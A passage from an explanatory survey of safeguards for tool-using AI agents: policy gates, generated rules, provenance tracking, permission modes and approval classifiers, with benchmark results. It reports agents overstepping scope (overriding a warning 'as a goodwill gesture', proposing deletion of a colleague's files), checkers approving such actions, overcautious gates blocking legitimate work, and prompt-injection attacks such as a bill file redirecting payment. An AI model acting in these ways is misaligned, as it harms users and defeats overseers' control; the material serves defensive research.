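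| Zhang, Kweon and Han | Qwen3-235B | 100 | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Zhang, Kweon and Han | Qwen3.6-35B | 200 | 73.0% | 75.5% |

A gate tends to help more when the agent does worse without one, but the benefit depends more directly on how often the agent attempts a forbidden write. Zhang, Kweon and Han replayed the ungated runs through their rules and found forbidden writes in 24% of Qwen3-235B's runs but only 3.5% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Qwen3.6-35B's mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in cancellations and bookings that the policy allowed, which a gate that checks eligibility can't detect.

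FORGE's results fit the same explanation. Three models each attempted 50 tasks, giving 150 model-task pairs. FORGE blocked something in 33 of those pairs, and success on them rose by an average of 31.1 points. These pairs account for the whole average gain, from 74.7% to 81.5% (33/150 × 31.1 ≈ 6.8 points). Generated rules also helped on the airline tasks in *NOMOS* (2026), where success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%.

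Gates add little when forbidden writes are rare. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without gates, only 28 of 1,390 runs included a forbidden call that changed data. LeanGuard stopped all such calls, and the success rate went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain. When refusals came without reasons, the success rate fell to 68.9%, which chance probably doesn't explain.

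The checks themselves take little compute because they need no model calls. FORGE typically completed each one in less than a millisecond. An average airline run took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1 and cost $0.266 instead of $0.257, partly because the agent needed extra turns after a refusal.

### Does the block help, or the explanation?

A rejection stops the write and tells the agent which rule it broke. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether the information alone would have helped as much. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested this on Qwen3-235B, with 100 runs for each version. In one version, the harness added the relevant facts and rules to tool results but blocked nothing. In another, it returned a forbidden call once with a warning, which the agent could override by sending the same call again.

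| Version | Success | Forbidden writes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 39% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The success rates in the three lower rows are too close to rank. Much of the gain in completed tasks may therefore come from better information, which a developer could supply without a gate. Only the gate reduced forbidden writes to zero. In one run with warnings, the customer said a colleague had already promised the cancellation, and the agent overrode the warning "as a goodwill gesture".

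### How often the gates were wrong

Reddy and colleagues also audited five candidate gates, including one for basic economy tickets that they left out of the main experiment. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked write. They then removed each gate in turn and measured the change in success.

| Gate | Blocks | Right | Wrong | Change in success when removed |
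|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

Of the 320 blocks, 63 were wrong, or about one in five. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. The same people wrote the cancellation gate from the same policy, but it never blocked a write wrongly.

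Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The gate's perfect record supports this, but the removal test supports it only weakly. Removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points, far less than expected if it were responsible for a 12-point gain. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points even though all nine of its blocks were right, and a larger set of six gates scored 46.0%, better than the four in the main experiment. The removal figures are therefore probably mostly noise. The gates may also overlap, since an agent that tries to cancel a ticket without looking it up can trigger two of them.

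The audit counts some harmless blocks as wrong. If the agent tries a correct write before reading the record, the read-before-writing gate blocks it, but the agent can read the record and try again. The audit covers only blocked calls, so it can't reveal forbidden writes that the gates let through.

Gates can also hurt particular tasks. With GPT-5.2, three tasks where a gate fired had lower success than without gates. The overall gain hides these losses, so a developer who tunes gates on one model has to check them again on the next model.

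### What a gate guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the guarantee as a theorem. An authorization function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ is correctly implemented, always gives the same verdict for the same input, contains no language model, and checks every action before it runs, then nothing the model outputs can cause an action to run that σ denies or that isn't on the list of known actions.

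This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the only route to the tool passes through σ. The theorem is useful mainly for stating its conditions, each of which can fail in practice.

The harness must check each write call, as *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing versions of a banking agent that had to verify a customer's identity before changing any data. One version divided the conversation into phases and was meant to allow writes only after the verification phase, but it sometimes misjudged the phase. Unauthorized writes occurred in 4.4% of its tasks, compared with 4.3% for an agent with no such control. Another version checked for a completed verification at each write call, and none of its 467 writes ran too early. It solved 49.0% of tasks, compared with 46.2% without a gate,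 a difference within the margin of error. The cost per task rose from $0.009 to $0.022, a high price for preventing violations in about one task in 25.

The facts supplied to the gate must also be true and current. If two refund requests arrive together, a gate may approve both because neither refund is in the database yet. To prevent this, LeanGuard marks a once-only operation as used before the tool runs.

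A fail-open harness meets the theorem's conditions only if the gate never crashes, so Reddy and colleagues' guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem's.

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem also doesn't show that the rules are good, since a gate that rejected everything would satisfy it. Sankar and colleagues came close to this in a test of resistance to attacks, in which LeanGuard had permission to read data but not to write any. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On ordinary telecom tasks, which rarely needed writes, it stayed at about 75%. LeanGuard's proofs establish that the program applies its rules as written, but not that those rules match the company's policy.

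A series of permitted writes can also defeat the purpose of a rule. Business-class tickets qualify for cancellation, so an agent could upgrade an ineligible ticket and then cancel it. Zhang, Kweon and Han report that the reference solution to one airline task does this, and their gate allows both steps. To prevent it, a developer would need a rule about earlier actions as well as the ticket's current state, which LeanGuard can express.

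Database checks don't cover policies that depend on what the customer has said. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested hand-written retail checks against simulated customers who kept pressing for forbidden actions. The checks used the tool call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results, but not the conversation. They cut the failure rate by about 12 points for three open models, but only from 36.0% to 29.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 28.2% to 26.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These failures include runs in which the agent did nothing forbidden but never completed the legitimate part of the request, which a gate can't fix.

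LeanGuard handles one common case, customer consent, by requiring a confirmation that covers one exact action and can be used only once. In the experiments, a separate model call produced these confirmations from the conversation. Some were wrong, and in those cases the gate relied on false evidence.

A gate on tool calls also doesn't control what the agent tells people. After the gate refuses a cancellation, the agent can still tell the customer that her ticket is cancelled. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

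## Can gates be generated from written policies?

To build Reddy and colleagues' gates, someone had to read the airline's policy, decide what each rule meant and write the code for each gate. The four gates covered only part of the policy, in which Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 requirements in *PolicyGuard*. Someone also has to revise the code whenever the policy or a tool changes.

Nobody can write all the rules for a general assistant in advance, because the right rule depends on the request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that sends email. The agent needs it when the user wants to update a colleague, but if the user only wants a summary of unread messages, a call to it may mean that one of those messages contained an attacker's instructions.

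A language model can write the rules instead, but a gate enforces wrong rules as strictly as correct ones. *NOMOS* describes a compiler, built at the company Corners, that turns a written policy into gates. The paper also measures how many of the model's rules are unusable.

### From a sentence to a rule

The compiler works in four passes, all ordinary code except the second. PARSE splits the policy into clauses. EXTRACT uses a model, Gemma 4 26B, to turn each clause into candidate rules. RESOLVE checks the candidates and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. MATERIALIZE writes the surviving rules to a file, along with the policy sentence behind each one. Because the model's answers vary, EXTRACT runs five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in most of the runs.

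The model picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the condition should restrict, but it doesn't write code. For the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it picks `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool that changes flights. Ordinary code then classifies the rule as a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some were reversed, so they blocked what the policy allowed.

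When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through. The compiler therefore generally uses preconditions for confirmations and authorizations.

People still have to write code to evaluate each of the 34 conditions in the fixed list, which covers three kinds of business. The compiler matches policy sentences to these ready-made checks, so it saves effort when the wording changes, but a new kind of rule needs new code.

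### The login rule that blocked the login tools

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools that look up a customer by email or by name and postcode, which are the only ways to authenticate one. Under this rule, the agent could never have used any tool in a retail conversation.

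RESOLVE finds this fault with a table that lists which tools can satisfy each condition. The repaired rule restricts the same tools as before, except those that can satisfy its condition. The other checks are about as simple and need only the rule, the tools' names and arguments, and a second table of the arguments that each condition reads.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
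|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few runs, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required a login at the airline, which has no login tool, so the rule would have blocked all 14 tools.

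The checks cover one rule at a time, so they miss pairs of rules that block each other. They also can't detect a rule that works but misstates the policy. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue.

To catch such mistakes, the designers replay the rules over recorded runs of an agent without gates. A rule is suspect if it would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 such calls. This test misses smaller errors. The basic economy rule also blocks cabin changes, which the airline allows on basic economy tickets, but the replay did not flag it. In an audit of 43 airline refusals from the replay, four were wrong for this reason. The designers' hand-written rule had the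 same fault.

### Which facts the gate accepts

To check a condition such as "the customer has confirmed", the gate uses only the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores anything the agent says, because the agent can misremember a conversation or repeat a false sentence, such as "the user has approved this transfer", that an attacker planted in a document the agent read.

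This works only if outsiders can't change the data in those fields. One banking rule allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker who first sends the user a small payment might count as a known payee. The attacks in these experiments could not create transactions, so nobody has tested this weakness.

### Fewer violations, and fewer writes

The designers tested the rules on the airline and retail tasks with Gemma as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. The third row of the table is the first row minus the second.

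| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Writes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Writes that broke none | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks solved | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many writes as it did without it. The gate blocked 226 attempts. The number of writes that broke no rule hardly changed, so nearly all the missing writes seem to have been violations.

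That conclusion depends on how one reads the policy. The airline requires an explicit "yes" before any change, and the designers count a second change made on the same "yes" as a violation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6%, and permitted writes fall from about 223 to 113. On this reading, the agent made about half as many permitted writes as before, although it solved more tasks.

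An agent that changes very little can do well on this benchmark. Kang and colleagues classify 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse, so an agent that made no writes could solve up to 48% of the tasks. Under the same rules, Llama 3.3 70B made 28 writes in 250 runs, down from 413, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs must have included no writes. The result is good evidence that the rules stop forbidden changes, but weak evidence that they help an agent make the right ones.

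Some violations got through because the compiler had missed a rule. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced nothing. It extracted candidates from only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections, and the gate gives no warning about sentences it doesn't cover.

The generated airline rules did at least as well as hand-written ones. Agents solved 47.6% of tasks with the generated rules, 42.8% with the designers' 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% with rules extracted by the commercial model. Only the gap between the generated and hand-written rules is larger than chance would easily explain. Corners has published the rules but not the compiler, so others can't yet repeat the extraction.

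### Permission from the user's request

Progent bases permissions on the user's request instead of a standing policy. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model lists the tool calls the request needs, with limits on their arguments. Ordinary code then blocks every other call.

Some needs appear only later. If the user asks the agent to do what a colleague's email says, the first list may allow only a search for that email. Once the agent has read it, the model can propose a new list. If A(P) is the set of calls that a list P allows, a solver checks whether

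A(new list) ⊆ A(old list)

The sign ⊆ means that the old list already allowed everything on the new one. When this holds, the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to approve it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the testers automatically approved every new list. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

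The designers of NOMOS then ran both systems on the banking tasks, with Gemma as the agent and as the author of Progent's lists.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

There were only 16 banking tasks. The designers ran each one three times without an attack and twice with each of nine attacks. With so few tasks, the 8.3-point difference between the two defences on harmless tasks could easily be chance. The designers also wrote the banking policy themselves, because AgentDojo doesn't include one, and revised it after seeing the first version block harmless work.

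The zero in the table also leaves out some harm. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the hidden instructions led the agent to send money to someone already in the user's transaction history. The rule allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them because they did not achieve the attacker's goal.

### A bill that the agent can't pay

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". The payee's account number appears only in that file. In the attacked version, the file also contains an instruction to pay a different account.

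Progent's list comes from the request, which doesn't mention an account number, so the list can't restrict the payee. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks on Progent occurred in this task and a similar one, "pay the bill, like last month".

The generated gate allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It blocks payments to the attacker's account, but also to the legitimate one. Both account numbers come from the same file, so a rule based only on a number's source can't distinguish them.

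This false block was rare in banking. The gate blocked three payments in the 48 harmless runs. Two were for this bill, and the third was a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account. Two lost runs would account for only about 4 of the 8.3 points by which success fell, and the rest came from runs in which the gate blocked nothing.

The same rule reduces success on harmless tasks much more where agents routinely act on things they have found by reading. Success fell from 75.0% to 70.0% in travel, from 87.5% to 65.0% in the office suite and from 90.5% to 14.3% in Slack. A typical Slack request is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to someone. The agent has to open a link that the user never typed, and many attacks try to make it do the same.

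The Slack rules show that safety and usefulness can conflict. In the first version, one rule checked for a `recipient` argument on tools that didn't have one, so it never blocked anything. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs, and the agent solved 57.1% of the harmless tasks. After the compiler repaired the rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 14.3% of the harmless tasks.

### Following data from its source

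A gate can make finer distinctions if it knows where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL does this. One model writes the plan as a restricted Python program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted documents. The program that runs the plan labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. An account number from a bill would carry the bill's label wherever the plan used it.

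FORGE, the Datalog monitor, records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks any email that goes to an outsider, depends on untrusted text and contains secret data. The rule also covers indirect influence, such as a summary of a summary.

FORGE can use a model to translate a written policy into Datalog. Its designers then check that every requirement has a rule and that the policy text supports every rule. As with LeanGuard, the formal guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* covers how the rules are enforced, not whether they were translated correctly.

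The choice of rules can matter more than the system that enforces them. In one AgentDojo experiment, FORGE enforced two different policies on a GPT-4o agent. The first blocked important actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text. The second checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from. Both policies reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to below 1%. The agent solved 83.7% of harmless tasks with neither policy, 33.2% with the first and 62.5% with the second.

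### Filling in the payee from a trusted record

*Trident* (2026) offers one solution to the problem of the bill. It uses three layers of policy. An administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task, for example that the agent may pay only vendors on file and at most $5,000. A model then writes a ceiling for the current task and a starting policy within it. This model sees the user's request, the root policy and the list of tools, but never any outside data. Before the task begins, ordinary code checks that

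A(starting policy) ⊆ A(task ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy)

The payment rule is a template that allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, which must be filled in from the company's vendor records. Suppose a caterer emails an invoice, and an attacker has added a line with new bank details. The email can affect which vendor the agent pays and how much, up to the limit. But the account number comes from the vendor's record, so the agent doesn't use the attacker's number. This also means the agent can't pay a new vendor until someone adds it to the records.

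The designers compared their system with CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the agent has to read outside content to find out what to do. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 when the testers granted every approval request.

| Defence | AgentDojo, solved without attack | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject, solved under attack |
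|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% |

CaMeL does badly on ReplanInject because it has to write its plan before reading the content that determines the plan. In 574 of 1,215 runs, its policy blocked a call that had nothing to do with the attack, because the call depended on untrusted data. CaMeL also reduces task completion on AgentDojo much more here than in its designers' main test, where, according to *NOMOS*, it solved 77% of tasks and an undefended agent solved 84%. The size of the reduction therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

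Progent is vulnerable on ReplanInject because the model reads tool results when it updates the list, so an attacker's text can influence the new permissions. Across four models, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded when the testers approved every update. For Trident, the range was 3.4% to 4.8%. However, ReplanInject favours a system like Trident that was built for this kind of task. Trident also costs more, at about 12 cents per AgentDojo run, compared with 3 cents for Progent and 1 cent for no defence.

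### Rules that depend on the conversation

Kang and colleagues found that an agent can check 29 of the 43 airline requirements only from the conversation or earlier tool results. One of these requires the agent to offer insurance and get an answer before booking.

Generated code that has no access to the conversation tends to block too much. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which turns a policy into Python checks on a call's arguments. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^4 (the share of tasks solved in all four runs) fell from 72% to 58%. Of the 26 airline tasks that require a write, the agent solved 13 in all four runs without ToolGuard and 5 with it. With GPT-5.4, pass^4 rose from 46% to 52%, because the checks stopped more forbidden writes without reducing the number of legitimate tasks the agent solved.

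Their own system, PolicyGuard, has a model check every proposed write against the conversation, the written policy and a generated checklist for the tool. The model either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Pass^4 rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three solved fewer write tasks. In a test of a simpler version of the reviewer, the agent succeeded in 26% of the 104 runs that required a write when the reviewer could see the conversation, and in none when it could not.

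NOMOS compared its gate with a rebuilt PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in success, but runs with PolicyGuard took 74% longer. With a small local model as the reviewer, pass^5 was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate. The reviewer can also be misled. In Kang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4, the agent handled all 24 tasks that called for a refusal correctly in every run. That number fell to 21 when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request.

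Kang and colleagues suggest that developers could combine such a reviewer with coded checks. For the airline, code could check the ticket's age and fare, and the model could check whether the customer had agreed to this cancellation.

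## Can people or a second model approve writes instead?

Coding agents can run almost any command on a computer, far too many for anyone to write a gate for each. Their harnesses therefore add a third option besides "allow" and "deny", which is to stop and ask. The user or, increasingly, a second model then decides whether the command runs.

### Allow, ask or deny

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that gives one of these three answers to every proposed tool call. It works through layers of rules in a fixed order and stops at the first layer that gives an answer:

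1. Deny the call if it fails a built-in safety check.
2. In read-only mode, deny any call that could change something.
3. Deny the call if it matches a prohibition set for this run.
4. Apply the rules of the user or the host application, each of which may allow, ask or deny.
5. Apply the rules of the chosen permission mode.
6. If no rule has matched, ask if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

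The order settles conflicts between rules. Suppose an airline normally allows its agent to cancel eligible tickets but wants no cancellations while it moves to a new database. A prohibition in step 3 overrides the usual permission in step 4. Within step 4, the first matching rule wins, so a narrow "ask" placed below a broad "allow" never applies. Step 6 departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults because it lets a tool run without approval if nobody has marked it and no earlier rule covers it.

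### Permission modes and sandboxes

Users rarely write all these rules themselves. They pick a permission mode, a ready-made set of rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mainly file reads in the working folders | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands | Code the user is reviewing |
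| Plan | Reads, plus commands a classifier approves | Exploring before making changes |
| Auto | Everything, subject to a classifier | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reads and pre-approved tools; the harness denies the rest | Scripts with nobody watching |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines only |

A user's "deny" rules still block calls in every mode, and no mode automatically approves a call that matches an explicit "ask" rule.

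An approval rule sets when an agent must stop and ask, while a sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for the two. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system typically confines Codex to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. Under the approval setting "on-request", Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to leave. Under "never", it doesn't ask. OpenAI uses "full access" only for "never" combined with no sandbox.

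A sandbox works even when the command's text is misleading. If an innocent-looking script tries to delete the user's photographs, the operating system blocks it because they are outside the project folder. But the same sandbox lets the script delete the whole project. It also can't distinguish a permitted ticket cancellation from a forbidden one, since both go through a connection that the agent needs. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's own Codex setup allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

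### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop reading them.

The approval rate can't establish this by itself. Let d be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous actions that the user rejects, and f the share of harmless ones that the user rejects. Then

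approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

If 3% of actions are dangerous, a user who rejects exactly those approves 97% of actions, but so does a user who rejects 3% at random and lets through nearly all the dangerous ones. The actual users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything automatically. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the rejection rates for plans and actions are hard to compare.

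Measuring c requires planting dangerous requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with fatigue.

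The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people protecting their own data may be more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, 13.6% is low enough that ordinary prompts look like weak protection.

Developers who review code carefully don't reliably take the same care when approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Actions that reached the internet or outside services got the least scrutiny. Of all respondents, 36% often approved them without close review, compared with 21% for reading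 passwords and other sensitive files.

Knowing about the risks didn't make developers review more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, and it doesn't show how much harm skipped reviews cause, since approving a harmless command quickly may be sensible.

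### Can people decide in advance?

Letting users set standing rules can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who don't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. In the third design, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

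| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Users set four rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups did.

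Participants may have welcomed some of these actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the study counted as overreach because nobody had requested it. The groups also weren't fully randomized, since Yan recruited extra people only for the third design.

People in all three groups rejected a larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were very different, but Yan's prompts may have been easier to judge because they described each action in plain language and there were at most 18 per session.

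For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A harness that creates an "allow" rule after ten quick approvals could make a tired user's habit permanent.

### How auto mode replaces the user

Claude Code's auto mode sends many of these decisions to a judge model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. As Anthropic described it in March, most actions never reach the classifier. Read-only tools run immediately. So do file edits inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Narrow "allow" rules still apply, but the harness suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and file edits outside the project go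 to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool results, which could carry a prompt injection. A separate check scans those results for attacks before the agent reads them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

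| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from real mistakes, but with 52 examples the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Those examples also include only actions that someone noticed.

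In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history, which the user never mentioned.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. These limits work like a retry budget.

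Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in it on every plan. Anthropic supported the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

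Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, would like more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

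### What outside tests found

Outside researchers have measured much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April. In a test with 253 actions that changed something, the whole system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper. Many of the misses were file edits, which skip the classifier.

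*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's correct answer is to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the checker approved the deletion.

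The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or any tool result. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that specified which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
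|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure rose from 54% to 67% on the original requests because the checker changed some verdicts when it judged the same 24 actions again.

Stating the scope helped far more than using a stronger model. It also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

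Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the checker should have blocked a deletion whose targets the agent had guessed, even without being told a specific rule against it. The high miss rates therefore reflect both vague requests and checkers that too readily approve choices the user left unspecified.

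Hiding tool results from the checker can also make it miss out-of-scope actions. Some tasks involved cancelling computing jobs by number, and only an earlier tool result showed who owned each job. In a separate test with several models, checkers that knew the scope but not the tool results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. An airline's classifier would have the same problem, because it would read the customer's claim about when she bought the ticket but not the booking record.

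### Judging what a command does

A command's text may also not show what the command will do. `make clean` normally deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, which saves the state of a container that has no network access, runs the command in it and records what changes. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the harness restores the saved state.

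The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command but a safe tool. With auto mode's ordinary classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When CAPER replaced the classifier, 6.9% did, and it blocked 2.0% of the harmless tasks. Both setups used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the 62.7% figure isn't a measurement of Anthropic's classifier.

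On a broader set of 682 tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%. CAPER also can't try out a payment or an email this way, because the harness can't undo either. A malicious tool could detect the container and act harmlessly until later, which neither benchmark tested.

### Three reports of deleted data

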